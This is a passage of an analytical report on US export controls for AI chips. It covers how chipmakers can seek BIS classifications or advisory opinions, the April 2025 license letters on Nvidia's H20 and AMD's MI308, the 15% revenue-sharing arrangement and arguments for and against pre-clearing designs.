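A chipmaker can also talk to officials informally. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the phone number and email address of the director of its AI, computers and telecommunications division for technical questions. The firm doesn't need a form or a finished design, and it can raise possibilities that it wouldn't want to put in a formal request. But officials have no deadline to answer, and what they say doesn't bind BIS. The firm also reveals its plans to BIS, which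 could change the rule.

AMD apparently sought some kind of advance approval for a Chinese version of its MI300-series AI processors. Fortune (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that AMD had hoped for a "green light" from the Commerce Department. AMD had designed the chip to comply with the export restrictions, and it was less powerful than those the company sold elsewhere. Officials told AMD that it was still too powerful and would need a license. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test* identified the chip as the MI309 and said its specifications remained unclear.

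Without the specifications, nobody outside AMD and the government can calculate the MI309's TPP or performance density. The reports also don't identify the procedure AMD used, which leaves at least three explanations:

- The chip was in 3A090.a. AMD could have misjudged this if it and BIS counted the die area differently, since the MI300 series stacks computing dies on top of other logic dies.
- The chip was in 3A090.b, and BIS refused to let AMD use NAC. The reported answer, that AMD had to apply for a license, is what a firm hears when a notification fails.
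- The chip was outside 3A090, but officials objected to it anyway. They would then have needed another legal basis for requiring a license, such as a letter to AMD.

The phrase "too powerful" fits the first explanation best, but it comes from people summarizing a private conversation. In any case, AMD got its answer after it had paid to develop the chip. Asking earlier might have saved AMD some of that money, if it could have described the design precisely enough for BIS to answer.

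### One chip at three stages

Suppose a US company is planning a data center inference chip with a TPP of about 2,300. The package will contain a 600-square-millimeter processor die and a 200-square-millimeter die that holds only SRAM, both made with modern transistors. If BIS counts the area of both dies, the performance density is 2.9 and the chip is outside 3A090. If BIS counts only the processor die, the density is 3.8 and the chip falls under 3A090.b.

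| Question | Concept | Finished design | Stock ready to ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does BIS count the SRAM die? | Advisory opinion | Advisory opinion or classification request | The same, but too late to change the dies |
| Which entry covers the chip? | The firm's own estimate | Classification request | Classification request |
| Can a given Chinese customer receive it under NAC? | No answer available | Notification, if the datasheet and customer are known | Notification |
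| Will BIS license a given sale? | Informal indication at most | Nonbinding opinion, or an application if there is a buyer | License application |
| Will the thresholds stay the same? | No answer available | No answer available | No answer available |

At the concept stage, the most useful question to ask BIS is whether it counts the SRAM die, because the answer can still change the design. If BIS doesn't count it, the company can enlarge the processor die to about 720 square millimeters or reduce the TPP to just under 1,920. If BIS hasn't replied when the company must commit to a design, the cautious choice is to assume the SRAM die doesn't count and give up about a sixth of the chip's performance.

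Once the design is finished, the company can request a classification. The same request could include a second version limited to a TPP of 1,900, which would be outside 3A090 on either reading. If BIS puts the faster version in 3A090.b, the company can sell the slower one in China and keep the faster one for other markets, or try to sell the faster one under NAC. NAC's restriction on data center products wouldn't disqualify the faster version, because it applies only to chips in 3A090.a.

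A company that doesn't ask BIS until the chips are in a warehouse can still use all of these procedures, but it may have to go through them one after another. If BIS took the full 14 days to classify the chip, 25 days to reject a notification and 90 days to decide on a license, the company would wait 129 days for its first answer on whether it could ship. It might be able to lower the chips' TPP with new firmware in the meantime, but it would then have to convince BIS that customers couldn't reverse the change.

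## Why regulators hold back from approving designs in advance

BIS will classify a finished design, but it won't promise that the company can still export the chip a year later. The agency doesn't seem to have published a full defense of this position, but officials' statements and how the government decides license applications suggest five arguments for it. More money and staff would weaken some of these arguments, while others would apply to any government that treats AI chips as a security matter.

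### An approval would show where the line is

On December 2, 2023, about six weeks after BIS tightened the thresholds, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip executives at a defense forum in California against designing around the new limits. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "particular cut line" and the chip enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day" (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*). Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* also quotes her complaint about what usually happens: "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line."

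Pre-clearance could make this worse if companies design as close to a limit as they can, and if they can learn more from an approval than from the published rule. Nvidia clearly designed the H20 close to the limit. If BIS approved a chip that was plainly outside 3A090, competitors would learn almost nothing. But if BIS approved a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second and refused a similar one with 5, competitors could work out an unwritten memory limit from the datasheet of the chip that reached the market, and Chinese buyers could ask for products built to that limit.

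The best objection is that companies find out about unwritten limits anyway, but later and at greater cost, when BIS refuses a license or sends a letter. If BIS cares about memory bandwidth, it can add a limit to 3A090, and a product just under that limit would then be harmless by BIS's own judgment. The argument for holding back is therefore strongest when BIS doesn't yet know where the limit should be.

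In her warning, Raimondo didn't tell companies where the limit was either. She later said Nvidia could sell most AI chips to China, but not the "most sophisticated, highest-processing power" ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China*. According to the South China Morning Post, she said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked her in a call to "tell us the rules". The government didn't require a license for the H20 until 16 months after the warning, under a different president.

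### A chip's importance can change before it ships

A new chip can take years to develop, and in that time AI developers may find new uses for it. If BIS had given Nvidia a five-year assurance for the H20 in 2023, when BIS was thinking mainly about training, the assurance would have bound the agency until 2028, even though officials were worried about inference by 2025.

A chip can also become less important. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the TPP of some members' products had nearly quadrupled over two years, and that those members expected further doubling or tripling. The association had pointed out in January 2023 comments that the government once strictly controlled consumer encryption and basic semiconductors, and released them when they became too common to control.

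But BIS has reason to worry more about approving too much than too little. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible". Under the new policy, an old chip can still be a concern even when newer ones are faster.

These concerns are a good argument against long assurances but a weaker one against short ones. BIS already takes a similar risk with its fixed thresholds. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider technical thresholds imperfect but feasible, and recommend monitoring and renegotiating them. But BIS can change a threshold as soon as it notices a problem, and a binding assurance would remove that freedom for the chip it covered.

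### An approval would limit the government in negotiations

The United States bargains with China over export controls. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, Transport Topics' reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, describes one example. In the fall of 2025, BIS introduced a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. Days later, China moved to limit US access to rare earth magnets, partly citing the rule, and the US government suspended the rule as part of a one-year truce.

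An assurance wouldn't have prevented that suspension, because it would only stop the government from tightening controls. But if China cut off magnets again, the United States couldn't respond by stopping sales of a chip it had promised to allow. It also couldn't offer access to that chip as a concession, since China would already have it.

The flexibility has drawbacks, too. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, blames the agency's delays on mixed signals since President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. She describes a leadership "unsure of the direction" in WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). If China believes every control is negotiable, it also has more reason to demand concessions.

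Still, this argument is the hardest to answer with a better procedure. Even a government that valued predictability would want any assurance to include an exception for a serious change in foreign policy, and a chipmaker couldn't safely build a product around such an assurance.

### BIS lacks staff and test data

Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes the rules and handles licenses, would review the designs. It had 217 positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The number of license applications processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 to 174 per position. BIS's budget roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, but most of the new positions went to enforcement and to a separate office for technology supply chains.

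By April 2026, the office had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees by Bloomberg's count, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. The average processing time rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, and BIS processed nearly 20% fewer applications, according to BIS annual reports cited by the US-China Business Council (2026).

Companies report much longer waits. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed 31 exporters, mostly chip companies, in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those who answered the question about review times, 56% said reviews averaged more than 180 days. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 31% of companies said they had licenses pending for one to two years. Both surveys were small, and companies with bad experiences had more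 reason to respond. But the official average covers all kinds of goods and presumably leaves out applications still waiting, so it may understate the delays for chips.

A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that the number of processed licenses fell partly because companies filed 15% fewer applications than in 2024 and partly because of the autumn government shutdown. But fewer applications should have made reviews faster. The shutdown began on October 1, 2025, too late to affect the 62-day average if that figure covers the fiscal year, as in earlier annual reports. One current and two former employees told NPR that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, personally screens applications, which may better explain the slower reviews. The White House defends what it calls a "nimble and hands-on approach".

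BIS can classify a chip from its peak rate and die area, but to judge how useful the chip would be for AI, it would also need data it doesn't normally collect on how fast the chip runs real models, both alone and in large groups. Before the chip exists, this data can only come from simulations by the designer, which has an interest in getting the approval. Some of the exporters CSIS surveyed also complained that BIS had too few people with enough semiconductor expertise.

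The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS in fiscal year 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* objects that the request focuses on enforcement and doesn't mention the backlog. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* is a little more encouraging. It reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 some of the money would pay for engineers and technical experts to strengthen licensing reviews.

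Lack of staff is the weakest of the five arguments in principle, because Congress could fix it. Few companies design AI chips close to the thresholds, so BIS might get a few dozen requests a year, compared with tens of thousands of license applications. One thorough review of a design could also replace some of the work of reviewing each sale, and BIS could charge a fee. But even with that money, BIS can't quickly replace an experienced semiconductor licensing director, so the shortage is a good reason not to start the program now.

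### Several departments would have to agree

If BIS alone could approve a design, it could commit the government to sales that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy would have opposed in a license review. If those departments also had to agree, approving a design could become as slow as licensing.

GAO found that the departments don't always work together well. Defense officials said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the departments had agreed on those conditions. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were redundant or didn't apply. Officials from the other departments also said that they sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a formal dispute, which would get them more information about the case.

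Government departments can make joint decisions quickly and reliably. Several departments sit on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. According to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, it handled 347 transactions in 2025 and cleared 67% of them within its first 30-day or 45-day stage, not counting days when a lapse in government funding paused the deadline. Once CFIUS clears a deal, the government normally can't reopen it unless the parties gave false information or broke an agreement.

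But CFIUS knows who the buyer is. A chip design has no buyer yet, so the departments would have to agree on the risk from every customer the approval covered. They might agree more easily if the approval covered only the chip and BIS still checked each customer.

### The case for giving assurances

Chipmakers want assurances mainly so that they can invest with less risk. In its 2023 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that companies have to plan for the rules several years ahead, and asked BIS for its longer-term plans or at least its general policy objectives. It cited four multinational-owned factories in China that reportedly had permission to keep receiving US equipment for only one year at a time. The association asked for at least two years, because the factories and their suppliers plan more than a year ahead.

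Raimondo predicted that if US companies weren't selling in China in ten years, it would be because China was "designing you out", not because of export controls. If she was right, an assurance would protect a market that was disappearing anyway. But, as the association warned, China might replace US chips faster if its companies couldn't count on getting them.

Assurances could also help regulators treat competitors more equally. When chip companies complain about delays, Kessler tells them to call him to get a license approved, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Several of the companies CSIS surveyed had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Small chipmakers are less likely to have such connections, so they would benefit most from a written procedure with a deadline.

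Companies might also give up fewer lawful sales. The association says that some companies "over-comply" because they don't understand the rules, and that compliance can cost more than a sale earns. In the CSIS survey, 20% of respondents were restructuring their business to avoid products in certain control categories, and several had stopped pursuing some opportunities because license decisions took a long and unpredictable time.

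This evidence mostly concerns waits for licenses, so it doesn't show how many sales companies lose for fear that BIS will control a chip that is still outside 3A090. The government may welcome some of this caution. A company that takes Raimondo's warning seriously might leave a bigger margin below the limit or not design a chip for China at all. Whether that is a loss depends on how dangerous the chip would have been.

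### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, analyzed a more general version of this problem in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the government decides what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, it leaves much of that decision until afterward. Rules take more work to write because someone has to settle the details in advance, but they are easier to follow and enforce. They therefore make most sense for situations that come up often.

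The thresholds in 3A090 are a rule, but Raimondo wanted something closer to a standard. Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* describes her plan for government engineers to go "toe-to-toe" with the companies' engineers and tell them which capabilities the government wanted to deny China. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had more confidence in rules. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, he called clear technical lines "more durable and effective" than relying only on case-by-case reviews and restrictions on particular companies.

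Chipmakers now face both a precise rule and a standard, because the government can still decide that a chip designed to meet the rule is too capable. Kaplow's reasoning offers some support for a standard here, since only a few chips a year come close to the thresholds and they differ in ways that are hard to predict. But each design is very expensive, so companies would also benefit greatly from knowing in advance how the government would apply the standard.

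Pre-clearance would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judge a single design before the company committed to it, without having to write a threshold that worked for every chip. But BIS would also have to study some designs that nobody ever builds.

A standard also works better if companies can talk to the people who apply it, and Raimondo wanted that discussion to be "continuous". BIS has since moved away from that. Maritime Professional reported in August 2025 that Kessler had urged staff to limit communication with companies. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) described the Commerce Department as emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry.

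### What other agencies promise

Several US agencies answer questions before a company acts, but they promise different things.

| Answer | What it covers | Who has to honor it | How the agency can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs ruling | The tariff category of a product | Customs officers at every US port | Usually with public notice, comments and a 60-day delay |
| Private letter ruling on taxes | The tax treatment of a planned transaction | The Internal Revenue Service, for the taxpayer who asked | Usually only for the future, if the taxpayer described the facts correctly |
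| Securities no-action letter | Whether staff would recommend enforcement | Nobody formally, though staff normally stand by it | Staff can withdraw it |

A customs ruling is the closest match to a BIS classification, because both place a product in a category on a list. Customs publishes its rulings, so other importers can see how it interprets the tariff schedule. BIS could also publish its classifications of AI chips, with confidential details removed, and give notice before changing its interpretation.

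But even a customs ruling doesn't protect an importer from a change in the law. If the president raises the tariff on a category, the importer must pay the new rate. Tax rulings have the same limit. A chipmaker that wants BIS to promise not to tighten the thresholds is therefore asking for more than customs or tax officials normally give.

A mistake by BIS can also do more lasting harm than one by Customs. If Customs puts a product in the wrong category, the government loses some revenue and can correct the category for later shipments. But a customer that has already received wrongly approved chips can keep using them for years.

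No-action letters may be the most useful model. BIS staff could tell a chipmaker that, based on current facts, they had no plans to recommend a license requirement for its design. The letter wouldn't bind the government, but the company would learn more from it than from a classification, which covers only the existing rule. Companies rely on no-action letters because securities regulators seldom go back on them. BIS staff would have to earn similar trust, which would be difficult while the under secretary can overrule them on almost any license.

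BIS already has a product-based system for encryption. A company submits certain encryption products for review once and can generally start exporting them to most destinations 30 days later. In comments from January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed something similar for the Notified Advanced Computing exception. BIS would review the chip and the end user once, then decide whether the company had to keep filing notifications or could just report its sales each year. Mistaken approvals are riskier for advanced AI chips, however. Encryption software is available worldwide, but few companies can make these chips, so a mistake could give a buyer something it couldn't get elsewhere.

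### Proposed remedies

A time-limited assurance would address much of the worry that a chip's importance might change, but its usefulness would depend heavily on when the period started. If BIS gave a two-year assurance for a concept that took three years to develop, the assurance would expire before the first sale. If the two years started when the design was finished and manufacturing took nine months, the company would have 15 months to sell the chip. That would suit a down-rated version of an existing chip better than a new one, which has to earn back much higher development costs.

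BIS could limit the possible damage further by capping the number of chips an assurance covers. An assurance for 100,000 chips with a TPP of 2,300 each would cover a total of 230 million TPP, or about 14,500 H100s. The government would then know the most computing power it was approving, although TPP doesn't measure how useful the chips' memory might be.

More modestly, BIS could promise to let companies fill existing orders after a rule changed. It would remain free to control the chip, and the company could avoid being left with finished stock it couldn't sell. This promise would need a cap too, because customers might rush to place large orders if they expected a change. It would also have to hold in urgent cases, such as in October 2023, when the government decided to apply its new rule to Nvidia early.

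A published register of licensed product types would help competitors most, but it would also come closest to publishing the line Raimondo didn't want companies to design around. BIS could reduce this problem by waiting a year before publishing each entry. The register should also include refusals, because a list of approvals alone would mislead chipmakers. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised a similar problem after the government released licensing data on two Chinese companies in 2020. It complained that the figures left out pending applications and restrictive conditions, and so gave the public a skewed picture.

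An appeal would do little good under the present system. Under Secretary Kessler decides appeals of license decisions, and Bloomberg's sources say he already insists on being able to veto nearly every license, so a company could end up appealing to the person who turned it down. A panel from several departments would be more independent, but it would take time from officials who are already behind on ordinary applications.

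Scheduled threshold reviews would be easier to introduce, because BIS wouldn't have to approve any particular chip. In 2023 the association asked whether the thresholds would change over time. A yearly review with published reasons would answer that question. It might lead BIS to lower a limit, but it might also lead BIS to raise one, since a TPP of 4,800 is about 30% of an H100's but only 9% of a B300's.

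Buyers would probably stock up before each review, and BIS would still need the power to act between reviews. The schedule would be of little use to chipmakers if BIS used that power often, but if BIS rarely used it, a company could plan to launch a chip just after a review and expect to sell it for most of a year.

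## License requirements imposed by letter on the H20 and MI308

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia directly that the company now needed a license to sell the H20 in China, and AMD disclosed the same requirement for its MI308. Both companies had designed these chips for China to comply with the published thresholds. The government did not change those thresholds, so scheduled reviews of them would not have protected Nvidia.

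### How an is-informed notice works

With an is-informed notice, BIS tells a particular company that it needs a license for exports it could otherwise make without one. Several sections of the EAR give BIS this power, each for a different danger. Section 744.23, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, best fits the H20. Under paragraph (b), BIS can require a license for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in, for example, a supercomputer in China. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. It can be oral, but a signed letter must follow within two working days.

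The notice binds only the company that receives it. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) that a company may therefore have to stop selling a product in China while a competitor that got no letter keeps selling.

Under section 744.23, however, the competitor, like anyone else, needs a license if it knows that a chip is going into a supercomputer in China, even if the chip is outside 3A090. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100,000 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, or 200,000 trillion at 32 bits, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. The H20 does 44 trillion at 32 bits, so about 4,550 of them in one such space would qualify. Nvidia therefore already needed a license for any sale it knew was meant for a cluster of that size, and after the letter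 it needed one even if it didn't know.

BIS doesn't have to propose such a requirement publicly first. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to invite comments on new rules and lets companies challenge the result in court, but in title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted export controls from those parts of the Act. The exemption also covers BIS's published rules, so BIS can put them into effect before reading any comments. The President must notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but this step is presumably unnecessary for a letter, which doesn't amend them.

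A letter also has much narrower effects than a change to 3A090 that brings the chip inside it.

| | Change to 3A090 | Is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Every exporter | The company BIS notified |
| Where competitors can read it | In the Federal Register | Nowhere, unless the recipient discloses it |
| The chip's classification | Changes | Stays the same |
| Other rules tied to 3A090, such as the data center control | Apply to the chip | Don't apply to the chip |

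Keeping the old classification can even hurt an applicant. Under the text of section 744.23 in force in April 2025, BIS reviewed most applications for China with a presumption of denial, but reviewed chips in 3A090 case by case unless they were the powerful data center chips in 3A090.a. Read literally, this gave a chip in 3A090.b a better chance than the weaker H20, which was in neither paragraph. The H20 could still have qualified for case-by-case review if an uncontrolled foreign chip performed the same function, and BIS may have set a different policy in the letter itself.

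### Earlier letters to Nvidia

BIS had restricted Nvidia's chips by letter before. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that this affected $400 million of sales already booked for the quarter. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and link speed. Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security’s Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) traced the requirement to a different section of the EAR, on military uses, and noted that BIS rarely sent such letters.

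Six weeks later BIS published the first version of 3A090, with a similar pair of tests. In October 2023 the government again contacted Nvidia directly, this time to apply newly published rules a few weeks before they were due to take effect. In both cases, other companies could soon read the limits, but they could not read the ones imposed by letter in April 2025.

### The April 2025 requirement

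On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), to the other D:5 countries, and to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. On April 14, it told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

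Nvidia didn't call this an is-informed letter in the quoted passage, but Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* concluded that the requirements for Nvidia and AMD appeared to take that form. The supercomputer explanation closely matches section 744.23, but the scope matches less well, because paragraph (b) allows BIS to require a license for exports "to a certain end-user", while the H20 requirement covered every buyer in more than 20 countries. Nvidia might have argued that BIS had exceeded its own regulation, but the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would have made that hard to pursue in court. The company also needed BIS's approval for other sales.

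Nvidia first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2025). The final charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused some materials, Chief Financial Officer Colette Kress said on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter, all from before April 9. It couldn't ship another $2.5 billion worth, and Kress expected it to lose about $8 billion in H20 sales the following quarter. The lost sales shouldn't be added to the charge, because they are what customers would have paid, while the charge reflects what Nvidia had spent or committed to spend on chips and parts.

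Kress complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the remaining stock, and that the H20 had no market outside China. Fortune (2025) also suggested that the chip's limited capabilities might make it hard to use elsewhere. But in the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge. The sale needed no license because the chip was still outside 3A090 and the letter covered only certain destinations and buyers.

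AMD's case was smaller, and it disclosed less. AMD said in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it had finished its initial assessment of the new requirement on April 15. The requirement covered the MI308 and applied to the same countries and companies as Nvidia's. AMD planned to apply for licenses but had no assurance of getting them, and it estimated charges of up to about $800 million. The filing doesn't mention bandwidth or supercomputers, so it doesn't show which features of the MI308 triggered the requirement.

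AMD later booked a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter, close to its upper estimate (AMD, 2025). Nvidia's charge was more than five times as large, but each company lost about 10% of a quarter's revenue.

### What a competitor could learn from the letters

Until April 2025, a chipmaker could reasonably assume that it was free to sell a data center chip outside 3A090 to an ordinary Chinese cloud company. The H20 was still within the thresholds after April 9, but Nvidia could no longer tell from that whether it could sell the chip.

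Kress said Nvidia had sold the H20 "with the approval of the previous administration", but that approval didn't bind the next one. She didn't explain what she meant, but it was probably some kind of informal acceptance, since the chip had needed no license.

Suppose a competing American startup that has received no letter is designing an inference chip for China with a TPP of 2,300, a safely low performance density and memory bandwidth of 3,500 gigabytes per second. The startup has read Nvidia's filing and wants to know whether its chip is likely to attract a letter.

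The filing seems to require a license for any chip that matches either the H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second or its interconnect bandwidth of 900. The startup's chip has slower memory, so it should be safe if its links are slower too. But on this reading the words "or combination thereof" add little, because a chip that is slower than the H20 in both respects can't match the two combined. The phrase would have a purpose if BIS had given Nvidia separate numerical limits, including one for the sum of the two bandwidths.

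Nvidia kept the memory bandwidth of two later products, the RTX 5090 D V2 and the RTX Pro 6000D, below 1,400 gigabytes per second, far less than the H20's. Press reports in August 2025 put the limit in the April license requirement at 1,400, which would explain both choices.

| Design rule the startup might follow | Memory bandwidth allowed | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey only the published thresholds | Any | BIS can send a letter at any time |
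| Stay below the H20 | Under 4,000 GB/s | Nvidia itself went much lower |
| Stay below Nvidia's newer products for China | Under about 1,400 GB/s | Nvidia may have had other reasons, and BIS may treat another company differently |

The startup's chip passes the second test and fails the third by a factor of 2.5. Following the third test is the most cautious option, but it means giving up most of the chip's decoding speed to meet a requirement that doesn't legally apply to the startup. It would be worth asking BIS for an advisory opinion before choosing which test to follow.

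Fortune reported that the controls now extended to the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents". A statement to the press does not require every maker of a similar chip to get a license, because under section 744.23 BIS has to notify a company individually or publish an amendment in the Federal Register. The startup could lawfully sell its chip to a Chinese customer if it had no knowledge of a prohibited use. But after a public warning about supercomputers, it would have a harder time claiming ignorance if a customer ordered 5,000 chips for one building.

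### The July reversal and the 15% arrangement

In mid-July 2025, about three months after imposing the H20 license requirement for the "indefinite future," US officials said they would lift the controls on the chip as part of an agreement with China in trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025). Nvidia still needed a license, however, and from August the government granted some for particular Chinese customers.

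By then Nvidia had written off much of its stock and, according to *Market Opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs*, had told Chinese customers that initial supplies would not meet demand. China's government also publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged buyers.

On August 11, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China in exchange for licenses, Fortune (2025) reported. A 15% share of the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship in the spring would be $375 million. White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said that the legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House confirms it's still figuring out the legality of revenue sharing*. At the end of August, Nvidia still described the payment as something officials expected,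 according to Fortune.

The most direct legal objection comes from the U.S. Code, in the law that gives BIS its powers, under which "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. The government could answer that it was taking a share of later sales, not charging for the application. A BIS official also told Export Compliance Daily that the payment wasn't written into the licenses as a condition (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025).

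Dong (2026), a lawyer at an advocacy group, argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the payment was tied to the licenses. Dong relies on Trump's own account of the bargain, in which he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something" in return. The lack of a payment condition in the licenses is also a problem for the government. Including one would have come closer to charging a forbidden fee, but without a written condition or a regulation, it is hard to see how the government could make either company pay.

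Dong's second objection is that only Congress can impose taxes. The Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a government service from charges that raise general revenue. A share of sales that could total hundreds of millions of dollars is unrelated to the cost of reviewing an application. The State Department does charge arms manufacturers an annual fee, as Tom's Hardware notes, but the amount is fixed and a statute authorizes it.

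The Constitution also forbids taxes on "Articles exported from any State". An argument based on this clause is weaker for the H20 because the chips are made in Taiwan and shipped from there. Dong acknowledges that some cases limit the clause to goods leaving US soil, though the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

The companies that would pay have little reason to sue, since they might lose their licenses if they won. Dong argues that others could, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and states that collect less corporate tax. They would have to show that the arrangement harmed them and overcome the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. Dong thinks they could overcome the exemption because courts can still stop an agency that plainly violates a specific statutory ban. The ban on fees is specific enough to make this plausible, but a court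 would first have to find that the payment was a condition of getting a license.

Critics of the arrangement also worried about its effect on other controls. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth, told Fortune that it made export decisions look like a matter of "political whim". This is a practical problem for chipmakers, which can roughly estimate how BIS will judge a chip's military risk but not what the chip will be worth in a trade negotiation.

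### Closing a gap or punishing compliance?

Supporters of the April requirement could point to a real weakness in the published rule, which set thresholds for arithmetic performance but didn't limit the fast memory that made the H20 useful for inference. The advocacy group ARI (2025) cited a report that Chinese companies had rushed to order $16 billion of Nvidia's chips, and urged BIS to issue an "immediate clarification" that existing controls covered the H20. Because the chip was outside 3A090, a new requirement was a more honest way to restrict it than a clarification would have been.

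The think tank IFP, quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that very likely broke the existing supercomputer rule, and that DeepSeek's supercomputer likely broke it too. The claim about DeepSeek is uncertain because the 2,048 H800s the company reported using could do about 137,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second with their ordinary cores, well short of the rule's threshold of 200,000 trillion. To reach the threshold, IFP would need to assume a larger facility or count the Tensor Cores, which do a less precise version of 32-bit arithmetic much faster.

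If IFP was right about Tencent, the problem was that the rule depended on what the seller knew, more than any gap in the thresholds. Nvidia can't easily see how many chips a customer will put in one building. Requiring a license for every sale addresses that problem directly. The requirement also fits the government's stated reason, but the bandwidth criteria don't fit that reason well. Fast links help a customer combine chips into a large system, but memory bandwidth has no effect on whether a system meets the EAR's definition of a supercomputer. The choice of criteria suggests that officials were at least partly concerned about inference, which they didn't mention in the explanation Nvidia disclosed.

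Nvidia complained that it had followed the rule and still lost billions. The government didn't treat its past sales as violations, and Nvidia kept the money from them. The company also knew the risk, because BIS had stopped sales of its chips by letter in 2022 and Raimondo had publicly warned against designing around the limits in 2023. But Nvidia couldn't tell from either event that memory bandwidth would be the problem, or when. It had built up its stock under a rule that BIS had left in place but could have changed at any time.

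A grace period would have reduced Nvidia's loss but weakened the policy. If the government had let the company ship the $2.5 billion of H20s it was holding back, Chinese buyers would have received over 50% more H20s that quarter. Miller & Chevalier thought BIS had probably chosen letters so it could act quickly against stockpiling while it worked out a new policy, which is a good reason for giving no warning in April.

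Speed is a poor reason for never publishing the limits. Section 744.23 also lets BIS impose this kind of requirement through the Federal Register, and because the rule would be exempt from public comment, BIS could have published it within days of sending the letters. All makers would then have known the bandwidth limits and been subject to them. Instead, BIS left memory bandwidth out of 3A090. It first published a memory bandwidth limit for AI processors in January 2026, but used it only to decide which license applications get case-by-case review, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes. A company that has received no letter therefore still cannot find a published memory limit that would make a chip like the H20 need a license.

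## Case-by-case licenses for the H200 and its equivalents

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that the US government would collect a 25% fee on the sales. AMD and Intel would get approval for similar chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. White House adviser David Sacks argued that such sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from trying harder to catch up. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent on US chips "a delusion".

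BIS implemented the decision in a rule dated January 15, 2026. The H200 stayed in 3A090.a, so Nvidia still needed a license for every sale to China, but BIS would now review applications case by case instead of presuming that it should deny them.

### A second set of thresholds

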